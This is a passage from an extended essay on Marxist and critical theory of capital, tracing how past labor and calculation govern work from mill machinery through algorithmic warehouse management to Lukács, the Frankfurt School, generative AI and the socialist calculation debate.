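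No owner has changed his habits, and the ten were trying to live modestly, not to take over the trade. Yet someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the trade had become much more intent on growth. The example assumes that profits stay at 10 percent and that heirs behave like their parents. The second assumption is doubtful for a family firm, since an heir who spends freely can use up his father's savings in a few years. Companies with hired managers may pass on the habit of saving more reliably.

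This case meets all of Elster's conditions. The churchgoers' habit enlarges their mills, which makes them richer, though they do not aim at this and need not notice the connection. The larger mills earn larger profits, and the same habit then applies to more money. Nobody is in charge of this loop, whereas developers train an AI model on purpose. In comments on student papers by Williams and others (*Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation*, 2004), Wright observed that selection among firms still works through the choices of owners, managers and customers. The explanation is functional because nobody needs to have chosen the successful features for the sake of profit.

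Many real owners reinvest with the ordinary intention of outgrowing their rivals. Selection can explain how businesses like theirs spread, but not where the first ones came from. Elster credited the sociologist Max Weber with studying that question in detail, but thought Marx had tried to deduce the answer from the concept of money.

Selection among firms is also weaker than natural selection. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), modeled firms that follow routines, grow when the routines pay, and look for new ones when profits fall. In their account, the survivors are not necessarily the best possible firms, because a routine that suits today's prices may not suit tomorrow's. Elster cited their work to argue against taking the comparison with biology literally. He added that a society's conditions usually change too fast for its institutions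 to catch up.

That objection is serious for any claim that surviving firms are ideally efficient, but less so for the claim about growth. Whatever the price of cotton, mills that reinvest their profits tend to outgrow equally profitable mills that don't. Firms that borrow heavily to expand are an exception, since a slump may bankrupt them first. It is therefore reasonable to say that capital behaves as if it sought growth, as long as this is shorthand for how money moves between firms. If Parliament taxed reinvested profits, owners and their accountants would look for a loophole, not "capital" itself, and a loophole that worked would spread as the firms using it grew and others copied them.

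The shorthand fails when it attributes foresight to capital as a whole. Suppose one mill owner keeps to a ten-hour day to spare his workers, and his capital grows by 3 percent a year. A rival runs twelve hours and grows by 5 percent. If each starts with £1,000, they have about £1,800 and £2,650 after twenty years, and the long hours have left the town short of healthy spinners. Spinners can move between mills, so the shortage hurts both owners despite the first one's restraint. Almost 60 percent of their combined capital is now in the mill that did more to cause the shortage. Either owner could have foreseen this and supported a legal limit on hours, but the process that shifted capital toward the second mill has no foresight.

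## How past labor directs present labor, from factory machines to algorithmic management

A spinner in a mill mostly deals with capital as a machine she has to keep up with. Marx called the work other people have already put into the machine "dead labor" and the work she does at it "living labor". He thought that dead labor directs living labor under capitalism, which seems odd at first because a spinning machine cannot give orders.

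### When the tools use the worker

Marx explained the idea in "Results of the Direct Production Process", an 1860s manuscript that he left out of *Capital*. He looked at the same job in two ways. As useful work, tanning is something a tanner does to a hide with a knife. "He does not tan the capitalist's hide", Marx wrote, because the tanner scrapes it the same way whoever owns it. As a business, tanning is a way for the owner to spend money on hides, knives and a tanner's working day and end up with more money. The hides and knives are then there to absorb as much work as possible, and these means of production "make use of the worker".

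The idea that past labor directs present labor has a practical meaning in a machine owner's accounts. Suppose a machine loses £125 of its value every year, whether it runs or not, because better machines keep coming onto the market. If it runs ten hours a day for 300 days, the loss comes to 10 pence for each hour of running (a pound was then 240 pence). Adding a night shift of the same length reduces this to 5 pence. The owner therefore has a reason to find people who will work at night, and the reason is stronger the more the machine cost. Sanderson, a steelmaker who opposed a ban on night work for boys, also complained that the expensive machinery he had money tied up in would lie idle half the time.

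### Formal and real subsumption

Marx used "subsumption" to mean bringing work under capital's control. Subsumption is formal when an owner takes over work without changing how it is done. Suppose a weaver sells her loom and goes to work for a wage on an identical one. She weaves as before, but her employer now owns the cloth, decides when she starts and makes sure she wastes no time. Her work also becomes steadier because she no longer has to wait for customers.

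Marx contrasted this employer with the medieval guild master, who also owned a workshop and paid journeymen. The guild limited how many journeymen a master could keep and told him what methods to use, and he could invest only in his own craft. Marx also distinguished this employer from the merchant who gave materials to home workers and collected what they made, since those workers still directed their own work.

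An employer who leaves the methods of work unchanged gets more surplus labor mainly by lengthening the day. If the day lasts twelve hours and six of them cover the worker's wages, a fourteen-hour day gives the employer eight hours instead of six. Subsumption becomes real when capital changes the work itself through machinery, applied science and the division of labor. If better methods across industry cut the labor needed to produce a worker's food and clothing by a third, four hours cover the same goods, and the employer gets eight hours of the same twelve-hour day. Marx called the gain from a longer day absolute surplus value and the gain from cheaper necessities relative surplus value.

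Unlike these sums, the distinction between taking over a job and redesigning it does not depend on the labor theory of value. Marx thought the takeover always came first.

### The machine as a ruling power

In *The Fragment on Machines*, part of the *Grundrisse* notebooks written in 1857–58 and first published in 1939, Marx described how machinery changes work. With a hand tool, the result depends on the worker's skill. In an automatic factory, the machine has the skill and strength, and its movements determine those of the worker, who watches over it and prevents interruptions. She doesn't know the science that makes it work, so that science acts on her through the machine "as an alien power". Marx concluded that the past labor embodied in machinery rules living labor.

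Some of that knowledge originally came from workers. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* traces this part of Marx's thinking to Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed calculating engines and studied factories. Babbage held that a new machine imitates an existing division of labor. Once a manager has split a job into steps so simple that each needs only one tool, an engineer can link the tools and drive them with a single engine. The design of the machine that later sets the workers' pace thus comes from their routines.

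Babbage also noticed that splitting a job saves wages. Suppose a twelve-hour job includes two hours that need a craftsman at 6 pence an hour, while a laborer at 2 pence an hour could do the rest. Hiring the craftsman for all twelve hours costs 72 pence, while splitting the job costs 32.

Marx added that machinery makes workers dependent only when it serves as capital, and he saw no reason to think that capitalism was the best arrangement for using it. Engels was less hopeful. In *On Authority*, an essay of the 1870s, he argued that a steam-driven factory imposes fixed hours and discipline on everyone in it, whoever owns it. Engels was right that spinners who owned their mill would still have to keep up with the machines, but they could vote to run them more slowly, which the spinners in Marx's mill could not do.

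In the fragment, Marx also predicted that direct labor would become a minor part of production as science and machinery took over. He thought that capital, which measures wealth by labor time, was therefore working "towards its own dissolution". Michael Heinrich, a German scholar of Marx, argued in a 2013 essay that *Capital* corrects this mistake. In Heinrich's account, Marx had not yet clearly separated labor as the making of useful things from labor as the source of value, and his theory of relative surplus value was still incomplete. As with the power loom, a machine that speeds up shirtmaking lowers the value of each shirt, not the value that an hour of labor adds. Cheaper shirts also bring employers relative surplus value. In 1858 Marx thought mechanization threatened capital with collapse, but in *Capital* he treated it as an ordinary way of increasing profit.

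Heinrich's objection does not affect the claim that machinery rules the worker, which Marx repeated in *Capital*. He wrote there that the conditions of work employ the worker in all capitalist production, but that only machinery turns this into a technical fact. (What would happen to capital if machines did all the work is a separate question.)

### Buying time and getting work

An employer who hires a spinner for a day has bought her time but still has to get work out of it. Labor process theory studies how employers do this and how workers respond. Harry Braverman, an American writer who had trained as a coppersmith, revived the subject with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers had taken the planning of work away from workers and left them only to carry it out.

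Braverman's main example was Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded scientific management. Taylor timed workers with a stopwatch, set a standard and tied pay to it. He claimed to have almost quadrupled the output of a laborer at Bethlehem Steel, from 12.5 to 47.5 tons of iron loaded a day, for a 61 percent raise, from $1.15 to $1.85. Historians have found that Taylor embellished the story, but it shows what he was trying to do.

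Critics objected that the workers in Braverman's account hardly fought back. The sociologist Michael Burawoy, who took a job in an American machine shop in the 1970s, found that the men treated beating their piece rates as a game, and so drove themselves to work harder. The economist Richard Edwards called the workplace "contested terrain" and divided an employer's control into direction, evaluation and discipline. Employers can direct people through the speed of an assembly line, for instance, or through job descriptions and rules in an office.

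### How ten pickers raise their own target

Software can now do all three. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. In a warehouse, it often forms a loop. A scanner records every item a worker picks from the shelves. A program uses these records to compute a standard, assigns the next items and scores each worker against the standard. The scores influence pay or discipline, while the scanner records the work that the program will use to compute the next standard.

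Suppose ten pickers collect 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 items an hour. The program sets the next week's target at the highest rate that at least eight of them reached, which is 90. Anyone who misses the target gets a warning, so the four slowest pickers aim for 95 to be safe. They all reach it, and the target for the third week becomes 95. They then speed up to 100, and the target for the fourth week becomes 100. The picker who began at 80 now has to work 25 percent faster to avoid a warning, although no manager has raised the target or changed the formula.

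The target climbs because people leave themselves a margin above it. If the slower pickers had aimed at exactly 90, the target would have stayed at 90. It also stops climbing once the pickers can't work any faster, unless the firm replaces them with people who can.

The choice of formula also matters. If the program had used the average of the first week's rates, the target would have been 100 at once, and four pickers would have fallen short instead of two. The records are the same in both cases, so someone at the firm has to decide what counts as slow.

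Last week's work therefore governs this week's, but less directly than a spinning machine governs a spinner. Threads break when a spinner falls behind her machine, but when a picker falls behind the target, nothing happens until someone, or a program with the authority to discipline her, acts on her score. The record has power over the picker only because the firm can dismiss her and she needs the job.

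### Six ways to control workers with software

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on such systems and identifies six mechanisms, two for each of Edwards's kinds of control. Employers direct workers by recommending and restricting, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding.

Software can direct workers through recommendations, which can be very useful. Crisis Text Line, a charity whose volunteers answer messages from people in distress, found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times as likely as "suicide" to predict a need for emergency help. Its software began moving such messages to the front, and the wait for people at high risk fell from 120 seconds to 39. At a telecommunications company, by contrast, salespeople received recommendations without reasons, often disagreed with them and only pretended to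 comply. The company eventually fired many of the salespeople. Software can also restrict workers by withholding options or information. Uber, for example, did not show drivers where a passenger was going until they had accepted the ride, so they could not judge whether it would pay.

Employers can record very small actions. In one large warehouse, handheld scanners recorded when a worker was late or searched the wrong bin, and a persistently low score triggered an alert to a manager. The delivery company UPS calculated that saving one minute per driver per day was worth almost $15 million a year. Customers often help rate workers, but they may be prejudiced and do not have to answer for their scores as a manager might.

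Ride-hailing platforms replace drivers by cutting off those whose ratings fall too low. Rewards can work like a lottery. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, most tasks paid about $1 to $2 an hour, but a few paid $10 to $20. Workers could turn down low-paying tasks and hope to find a better one.

Marx expected capitalists to become employers first and redesign the work afterward. Drivers and couriers on these platforms fit that sequence badly, because the platforms have redesigned the work without formally becoming employers. Many of these workers own the car or bicycle they use, and the platforms treat them as independent contractors, much like the people who worked at home for a merchant. Yet the software controls the details of their work more closely than many factory overseers could.

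### How common it is

Kellogg and colleagues drew heavily on studies of online platforms, which show how the mechanisms work but not how many people work under them. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) addresses that question with a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of the organization's mostly wealthy member countries. The survey covered 15 ways of using software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90 percent of managers said their firm used at least one, compared with an average of 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan.

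These numbers are high partly because the broad definition includes software that only collects data on working time, with no AI and no automatic decisions. But that cannot explain all of the American figure, since more than three-quarters of managers in the United States reported ten or more of the 15 uses. Across the six countries, more firms used software to reward good work (23 percent) than to punish poor work (14 percent).

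The managers mostly liked the tools, and 60 percent thought their own decisions had improved. But nearly two-thirds of those who used them had at least one concern, according to the OECD. The most common, at 28 percent, was unclear accountability when the software made a wrong decision, followed by decisions whose logic people could not follow and poor protection of workers' health, at 27 percent each. Managers have little reason to exaggerate such problems, though they may know less about them than the workers do.

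### Speed and injuries in Amazon's warehouses

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), from the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, examines a single employer, Amazon, in much more detail. The committee's majority staff, under Senator Bernie Sanders, investigated the company's warehouses for 18 months. They received accounts from nearly 500 current and former workers and interviewed 135 people. Workers supplied more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos, while Amazon supplied 285 documents.

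Pickers in warehouses with robots described targets of up to 450 items an hour. Workers who sealed small packages in a machine had a target of 600 an hour, or one every six seconds, which adds up to 5,400 over a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. A packer at a warehouse near St. Louis got a card that divided her job into steps and allowed 37 seconds for all of them. A manager sent another worker an on-screen message with her rate for the morning and her rank, eighth out of 63.

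Amazon had said publicly that it has no fixed quotas. In its reply to the report, it wrote that its expectations follow from how much each site's workers get done from week to week, with allowances for things like the season, and that it asks only for what the vast majority of the team shows to be doable. This is close to the rule in the example of the ten pickers. Such a standard isn't fixed, but a picker still has to meet it, so the company and its critics disagree more about what to call the loop than about the loop itself.

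The committee and Amazon disagree more about injuries. The committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those at other companies' warehouses in each of seven years. Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with those of employers that have more than 1,000 workers. It also notes that its rate of recorded injuries in the United States fell by 28 percent between 2019 and 2023 while its deliveries became faster. The rate could still be high after that fall. Faster deliveries also do not show that pickers worked faster, since Amazon attributes them to keeping goods closer to customers.

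The most contested evidence comes from Project Soteria, an internal Amazon study that began in 2020. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon had stopped disciplining workers for missing speed requirements and given them more time off. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the project team found that both policies reduced the risk of injury and asked to keep them. Senior leaders refused, partly because they worried about productivity and late deliveries.

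Amazon answers that its own economists found the study's methods flawed. It also cites a judge in Washington state who heard six weeks of testimony and ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. The ruling, which survived an appeal, is serious evidence against the claim that the pace causes injuries, but it does not establish that the pace is safe.

Amazon also objects that 135 interviews cover about 0.018 percent of its frontline workforce. The way the investigators found these people is a bigger problem than the small number. A random sample of 135 would give a rough idea of what most workers experience, but people who answer a call from a Senate investigation are likely to have complaints. Their accounts and photographs are good evidence that the targets exist, but they can't reliably show how many workers suffer from them.

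### Who gives the orders?

By Lazar's test, the power over a picker belongs to the owners, who control the program that directs her. The program may seem to her to be in charge because it tells her where to go, times her and reports her if she is slow, and her supervisor may have no power to change the target. Amazon's pandemic policy is an example of the owners' control. The company's leaders stopped the discipline for slow work and later decided not to make the change permanent.

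Companies that use similar software for similar work can also treat people very differently, which suggests that the technology alone doesn't determine how workers live. Kellogg and colleagues cite a comparison of Mechanical Turk with CloudFactory, another company that divides online work into small tasks. Mechanical Turk let workers compete freely for tasks, so they had to be constantly on call. CloudFactory organized the work more like an assembly line, so workers competed less and were freer to choose their hours.

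Employers can gain from giving the impression that their management systems run without human direction. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a company that describes its system as fully automatic may be playing down its part in setting the targets and penalties, which makes it harder for workers to know whom to blame. Ferrari and Graham similarly argue that the way platforms talk about algorithms is part of how they govern workers spread over many places.

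Still, software can produce outcomes that no one at the company chose. The Senate investigators found that Amazon had dismissed injured workers who were on approved medical leave, often because its time-tracking systems had failed. No manager wanted to fire those particular people, but the company decided to let the system start the dismissal process, and it could have required someone to check. A system that learned its own way of setting targets would be harder to understand, but the company would still choose what it maximized and whether to act on its targets.

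Human review of a program's decisions can also be a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had cut off from its app. Uber maintained that its staff reviewed such decisions, but the court found that for several of the drivers the human involvement was little more than symbolic. An employee who approves whatever the screen recommends is carrying out the program's decision, even if the company could have told her to do otherwise. The software can thus direct junior managers as well as workers, while remaining a tool of the people who run the company.

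### How workers push back

The ten pickers can lower their own target, though they may not realize it. If three of them agree to pick only 80 items an hour, no more than seven can exceed 80, and the next target falls to 80 whatever the other seven do. The three have to accept one week of warnings. Taylor's workers held back in this way, and he called it soldiering. The firm can respond by using an average or by taking the target from a different warehouse, so the pickers' success depends partly on whether they can find out the formula.

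Employers therefore benefit from keeping their formulas secret. One online labor market replaced a transparent star rating with a score that workers could not interpret, to prevent them from manipulating it. Trying to escape monitoring can also backfire, as it did when US airport screeners tried to avoid being seen and their managers increased the surveillance. Software that gives each worker different rewards and penalties also makes it harder for workers to share tactics, since they may not face the same rules.

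Kellogg and colleagues use "algoactivism" for the whole range of resistance, from individual tricks to organizing, public argument and lawsuits. Amazon workers have tried to organize in several states, and those in the Amazon Labor Union voted in 2024 to join the Teamsters union. By the time of the Senate report, four states required warehouse employers to tell workers about their quotas and the penalties for missing them. California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over quotas in June 2024. Disclosure laws give workers something specific to contest, though they don't by themselves slow the pace of work.

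Some employers consult their workers before they introduce such software. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which workers, managers and works council representatives could agree on a design that they thought would improve jobs while keeping the productivity gains. Agreement is easier in a laboratory, where nobody's job depends on the result. In a Finnish survey published by FEPS, a European think tank, fewer than half of the workers were satisfied with what their employer told them about algorithms or felt they could influence decisions about their use.

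### What European law requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gives workers a legal right to some of these powers. It covers people who get work through digital labor platforms, such as couriers and drivers. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls them, the law presumes they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Their status depends on who controls the work, not on what the contract calls them, so a courier can count as an employee even if she owns her bicycle.

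The directive's rules on software also protect self-employed platform workers. Platforms must tell workers what the systems monitor and what kinds of decisions the systems make or support. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while workers are off duty. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. After the Uber case, much will depend on whether the people who make these decisions have the time, training and authority to overrule the software.

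EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. A courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until her country has passed a law to implement it, so her protection depends on what her parliament has enacted and whether inspectors enforce it.

Warehouse pickers who work directly for a company like Amazon fall outside the directive, even though software may control them just as closely. The OECD reports that Europe is debating a broader law on algorithmic management, after European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for an initiative. Until such a law exists, pickers have to rely on general rules about data protection, health and AI, and on what their unions can negotiate. The EU's AI Act covers only some of the software, because a program can set a target from last week's records without using AI.

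## Reification and technological rationality in Lukács and the Frankfurt School

Human review does little for a courier if the reviewer looks only at the scores the program used. The reviewer may think this way without being forced to and without owning any part of the company. György Lukács believed that people throughout a capitalist society, rich and poor, come to treat human relations and capacities as things that obey fixed laws. He called this reification. Marx had mostly traced capital's power to ownership and exchange. Lukács also traced it to a way of reasoning that grows out of them, and some of his successors in the Frankfurt School, a circle of German philosophers and social scientists, came to see that reasoning as the deeper problem.

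### Fetishism and calculation

*Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat* (Lukács, 1923) extends Marx's theory of commodity fetishism to courts and government offices by drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, who held that modern business depends on calculation. Suppose a mill owner is considering buying machines that will take ten years to pay for themselves. He has to estimate the price of yarn and whether courts will make his customers pay their debts, and he can't predict the courts if judges follow their own sense of fairness in each case. Weber thought that capitalism therefore needed a judge who was more or less "an automatic statute-dispensing machine", where the files and the fee go in at the top and a judgment comes out at the bottom.

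To make factory work calculable, managers have to break it into parts. A bootmaker knows from experience roughly how long a pair of boots takes. Once a factory has divided the job into small repeated operations, a manager can time each one, add up the times and give the worker a fixed quota. Her personal habits, such as working in bursts, then count among the "mere sources of error".

Lukács called the resulting attitude contemplative, by which he meant passive. The worker watches a process that runs by its own laws, and all she can do is adapt to it. He thought employers were in much the same position, because they try to predict the market and profit from it without supposing they could change how it works. Insurers similarly work out how many mills are likely to burn down and set their premiums to match. Officials fit people's troubles into standard categories. In journalism, which Lukács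 considered the most grotesque case, people sell their temperament and powers of expression whatever their own convictions.

Lukács acknowledged that large-scale forced labor is much older than capitalism, citing canal building in Egypt and the mines of Rome. But he argued that the societies around those projects were organized on other principles, whereas under capitalism the worker's fate becomes typical of everyone's. He also saw a limit to the calculation. A hundred mills may each plan their yarn output to the pound, but nobody plans the total, and in a slump they find they have made more than people will buy.

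### A commodity that knows itself

If employers and officials share the worker's passivity, it is hard to see who could end it. In *History & Class Consciousness*, Lukács assigned that task to the working class. When a mill extends its day from ten hours to twelve, the owner changes a figure in his accounts, but the spinner loses two hours of her life every day. She therefore has a reason to see that her labor-power is more than a quantity, and that the wage conceals a relation between people. Lukács called this awareness "the self-consciousness of the commodity".

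Lukács believed that such knowledge was already practical. He argued that when workers understand themselves as commodities, their understanding changes the thing they understand, since they are the commodity on which capitalism rests. A slave's understanding of slavery, by contrast, leaves the institution as it was. Lukács described the working class as the "identical subject-object" of history, meaning that it makes society, is treated as an object by it, and can come to recognize itself in both roles. He did not expect this of officials, who sell the thoughts and feelings they would need to rebel and also have pensions and hopes of promotion.

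The Lancashire workers questioned in 1848 are evidence against Lukács. Many of them understood their position well, but they kept working long hours because unemployed men would have taken their places. They lacked a way to act together. Lukács could answer that he meant an "imputed" consciousness, roughly what workers would think if they fully understood their situation, rather than their actual opinions. That answer means surveys cannot refute the theory, but it also leaves a gap between the theory and anything real workers might do.

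Lukács eventually agreed, writing in his *Preface to the New Edition* (1967) that it would have been a miracle if this imputed consciousness had turned into revolutionary action. He called his subject-object an attempt to "out-Hegel Hegel", and his confusion of alienation with objectification a "fundamental and crude error", since people objectify their thoughts whenever they speak. He suspected that this error had helped the book succeed by letting readers mistake a social problem for a permanent feature of human life.

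Lukács wrote *History and Class Consciousness* before the 1844 manuscripts were published, in which Marx distinguished objectification from alienation. The German philosopher Herbert Marcuse was one of the first to discuss the manuscripts, in *The Foundation of Historical Materialism* (1932).

The correction weakens the case against calculation itself, because whether measurement harms a worker depends on who measures and what they use it for. A clock lets an employer time a spinner, but it also lets an inspector prove that the employer kept her past the legal limit. If she sues for unpaid wages, she may prefer Weber's predictable judge to one who dines with the mill owner and follows his own sense of fairness.

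### From mastering nature to mastering people

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, two leading members of the Frankfurt School, wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) while in exile in the United States during the Second World War. The working class had not stopped Hitler, and Horkheimer and Adorno no longer relied on it to end reification. In the opening chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, they traced calculating reason back far beyond capitalism, to people's earliest attempts to free themselves from fear by controlling nature.

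Horkheimer and Adorno argued, roughly, that people have to treat things as interchangeable examples in order to control them, as scientists treat laboratory rabbits. People also have to control themselves by giving up immediate pleasures, and they can do more if they command other people's labor. In the end they look at other people as they look at things, asking only what can be done with them. Horkheimer and Adorno compared enlightened thought to a dictator, who knows people "to the extent that he can manipulate them".

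Horkheimer and Adorno found this pattern in Homer's story of the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus plugs his rowers' ears with wax and has himself tied to the mast. The rowers can keep working because they cannot hear the song, while Odysseus hears it but cannot act on it. When he signals to them to untie him, they leave him bound because they know only that the song is dangerous. Like the mill owner who dares not shorten his workers' hours, Odysseus is both master and captive. But he is tied up because survival demands self-control, not because of competition, so the rowers would still need the wax if they owned the ship.

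This differs greatly from Marx's view that workers would be free once they controlled production together. Horkheimer and Adorno still considered the role of owners, though. They wrote that company chairmen make conscious decisions and appeal to an "objective necessity" that only their subjects believe in.

They also wrote that "The instrument is becoming autonomous". In context, this is partly hopeful. Rulers need language, weapons and machines to control everyone else, but everyone else must then learn to use these instruments, so the rulers cannot keep them entirely under their own control. Although the line now sounds like a warning about AI, it does not predict machines with a will of their own.

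The weakest step in the argument is from controlling things to controlling people. A doctor can treat bacteria as interchangeable specimens to save a patient whom she treats as a person. Horkheimer and Adorno showed that control of nature and control of people have often gone together, but a myth and a history of ideas cannot show that one must lead to the other. Their argument is itself reasoning, so if all reasoning served domination, readers would have no grounds to trust it. Their reply that thought can recognize its own part in domination is a good one, but it implies that reason can do more than calculate.

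### How efficiency can hide a decision

Marcuse's *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology* (1941) gave a more down-to-earth account of how people's reasoning had changed. It began with an ideal of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when being rational meant judging society by one's own thinking. Competition later favored the most mechanized firms, which grew very large. Most people ended up working toward goals they had not set, and being rational came to mean finding the best way to reach them, a form of reasoning Marcuse called technological rationality.

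Marcuse's example is a man driving to a distant town. The map gives him the best route, and signs direct him to a beautiful view where someone has built a parking space. Marcuse admitted that all this is for the driver's benefit, and that anyone who insisted on finding his own way would seem a crank. The driver does best by following "the anonymous wisdom which ordered everything for him".

The driver still chooses where to go, so this is a mild kind of unfreedom. But somebody decided where the highway would run and which towns it would bypass, and a driver who asks only for the fastest route will never think about that decision. Marcuse saw the same thing in the work of Frederick Taylor, who promised to replace the arbitrary power of managers with "the government of fact and law". Timing a laborer with a stopwatch can show how much iron he can load in a day, but not whether he ought to load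 that much or what pay would be fair.

In 1941 Marcuse still thought that technology could promote liberty as well as authoritarian rule, though he described Nazi Germany as a "technocracy" that used efficient methods for terror. He was gloomier about the prosperous postwar democracies. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) argued that dependence on a master had gradually given way to dependence on the "objective order of things", such as economic laws. He called life in rich countries a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". He thought that some people still dominated others, but that the basis of this domination had changed and it was harder to recognize because it looked like good sense.

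Marcuse's claim is hard to test. If discontent shows that people are unfree, and contentment shows only that they have adapted, no one's testimony could refute it. The claim is easier to test when it concerns a particular standard of efficiency. Suppose one spinning machine makes 20 pounds of yarn an hour and injures four workers a year, while another makes 18 pounds and injures one. The first is more efficient only if injuries don't count, and an investigator can find out who decided not to count them.

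### Habermas on technology and communication

Jürgen Habermas, a younger Frankfurt philosopher who had been Adorno's assistant, thought Marcuse blamed technology for a problem that had another source. Marcuse had suggested that a free society might develop a different science and technology that treated nature as a partner. In *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968), Habermas replied that people in every society have an interest in controlling their surroundings because they have to work to stay alive. Tools extend what hands, legs, eyes and brains already do. Spinners would want thread that didn't break under any economic system, even if they owned the mill.

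In his view, people mistakenly treat questions about how to live together as technical ones. Engineers can find out how fast a machine can run, but the people concerned should debate and decide how long a spinner works at it. When experts present their own answer as a technical finding, they take that decision away from everyone else.

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas also defended money and administration, within limits. He called them steering media because they coordinate what people do without requiring them to agree on reasons. A weaver can buy yarn without convincing the spinner that more linen is needed. A large society could not function if people had to discuss every purchase. The harm begins when money or official rules displace conversation in activities that depend on mutual understanding, such as raising children, teaching and political debate. Habermas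 called this the colonization of the lifeworld. For example, if a school starts paying teachers according to test results, a teacher and a parent who used to talk about what a child needed may now talk mainly about the score.

Habermas's account explains why the same ledger can be useful in a shop and harmful in a classroom, which Lukács could not easily explain. But it understates what is wrong with the mill. Habermas thought money and administrative power properly coordinate the economy, so a spinner with no say over her work is not, for that reason alone, a victim of colonization. The philosopher Axel Honneth objected that workplaces also run on shared norms. Nancy Fraser pointed out that families, which Habermas placed on the side of communication, are also places of unpaid labor and male power.

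### Machines that could have been built differently

The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg, a former student of Marcuse, tried to keep what was useful in his teacher's critique of technology. *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology* distinguishes two strands in Marcuse's critique. In one, capitalism has adapted technology to its own purposes, and people freed from capitalism could put technology to better use. In the other, technical reason inherently serves domination, so no redesign could help. Feenberg himself holds that engineering knowledge usually leaves several workable designs, and that social interests help decide which one gets built. He therefore also criticized Habermas for treating technology too much as neutral control.

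Feenberg gives the example of American steamboat boilers, which often exploded. Philadelphia began consulting experts on safer designs in 1816, but owners and boilermakers resisted regulation, and Congress passed an effective law only in 1852. Feenberg puts the deaths in the meantime at 5,000. Once the law was in force, engineers took a proper boiler to mean a safe one, and the political choice behind that standard was easy to forget.

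An owner who installed a safer boiler when his competitors did not might have lost business to cheaper boats, so the unsafe design was as much a result of competition as of a way of reasoning. Feenberg's approach is useful because it gives critics specific things to look for: a workable alternative, the people who rejected it, and their reasons. For instance, a critic of the software that manages warehouse workers could ask why its designers left injuries out of the formula for a target.

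### Generative AI and the "Inversion"

*Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (Berry, 2025) extends this tradition to AI systems that produce text, images and music. Berry takes the term "Inversion" from YouTube engineers. In 2013, when bots made up about half of the site's traffic, some employees feared that its fraud detection would start to treat bots as real viewers and people as fakes. Berry thinks a similar reversal may happen in culture, so that people assume a machine made something unless they have proof that a person did.

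Marxists use "false consciousness" for people's mistaken ideas about their place in society. Berry argues that the Inversion leads to "post-consciousness", in which people can no longer clearly separate their own thinking from what machines have generated. He also uses the term "mathematical romanticism" for the way people describe AI as both exact mathematics and a living thing that learns and creates. He complains that this talk hides the workers and equipment behind the systems. Compact similarly calls belief in autonomous AI a fetish.

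Berry's evidence is thin. He has noticed that his students would rather ask a language model than a search engine, even for a dictionary definition, but earlier students also switched to a more convenient machine when they gave up dictionaries for search engines. He cites Meta's removal of 1.6 billion fake accounts in a quarter as a sign that synthetic engagement may exceed human interaction, but the number of removed accounts does not show how much they posted or whether anyone read it. Berry analyzes no data of his own and says the effects on collective memory need more empirical work.

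Long before generative AI, Horkheimer and Adorno complained that mass culture made people alike. To show that generative AI does something new, researchers would have to compare it with other media. They could randomly assign people to read either AI-generated articles or equally repetitive articles by human writers for several months, then test how well each group remembers its earlier opinions and recognizes genuine photographs. If both groups did equally badly, the problem would be repetitive media, not AI. If only the AI group did badly, the result would support part of Berry's theory, though not yet the part about capitalism.

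Berry's example of music streaming shows how to test that part. Swindlers use software to produce endless tracks and fake accounts to play them, and by one estimate such plays made up as much as 10 percent of all streams in 2021. Berry describes this as a circuit that creates value seemingly without human listeners. But someone has to fund the payments. Suppose a platform collects £10 a month from each of 100 accounts and divides the £1,000 among tracks in proportion to their plays. People hold 99 of the accounts, and their plays total 9,000. A swindler holds the other, and his software plays his own tracks 1,000 times. He gets back £100 for his £10, and the musicians whom people listened to share £900 instead of the £990 they would have shared without him.

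In this example, the swindler has created nothing and has taken £90 that human listeners paid. If the platform instead divided each account's £10 among the tracks played on that account, he would get back only his own £10 and would have no reason to run the software. A platform could test this by changing its rule. If the fake listeners disappeared while the music software stayed as good as before, the cause would be the payment rule, which the platform's managers can change without altering anyone's consciousness.

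## Markets as distributed computers in the socialist calculation debate

A streaming platform's managers can change how it divides revenue because someone at the company wrote the rule. Nobody wrote a rule for the price of linen, but it still falls when more people take up weaving and rises when they stop. In the twentieth century, the socialist calculation debate took up the question of whether a society without private owners could work out what to produce. During this debate, economists began to describe price changes as a calculation that buyers and sellers carry out together without knowing it. If they were right, people lived with a powerful calculating system long before anyone built an electronic one, though that doesn't settle whether such a system could want anything.

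### Mises and the missing prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate in 1920 with his essay *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He imagined a society that owned its land, factories and machines in common. Its members might still trade bread and boots, which would then have prices. But nobody would buy or sell a steelworks or the steel it made, so these would have no prices.

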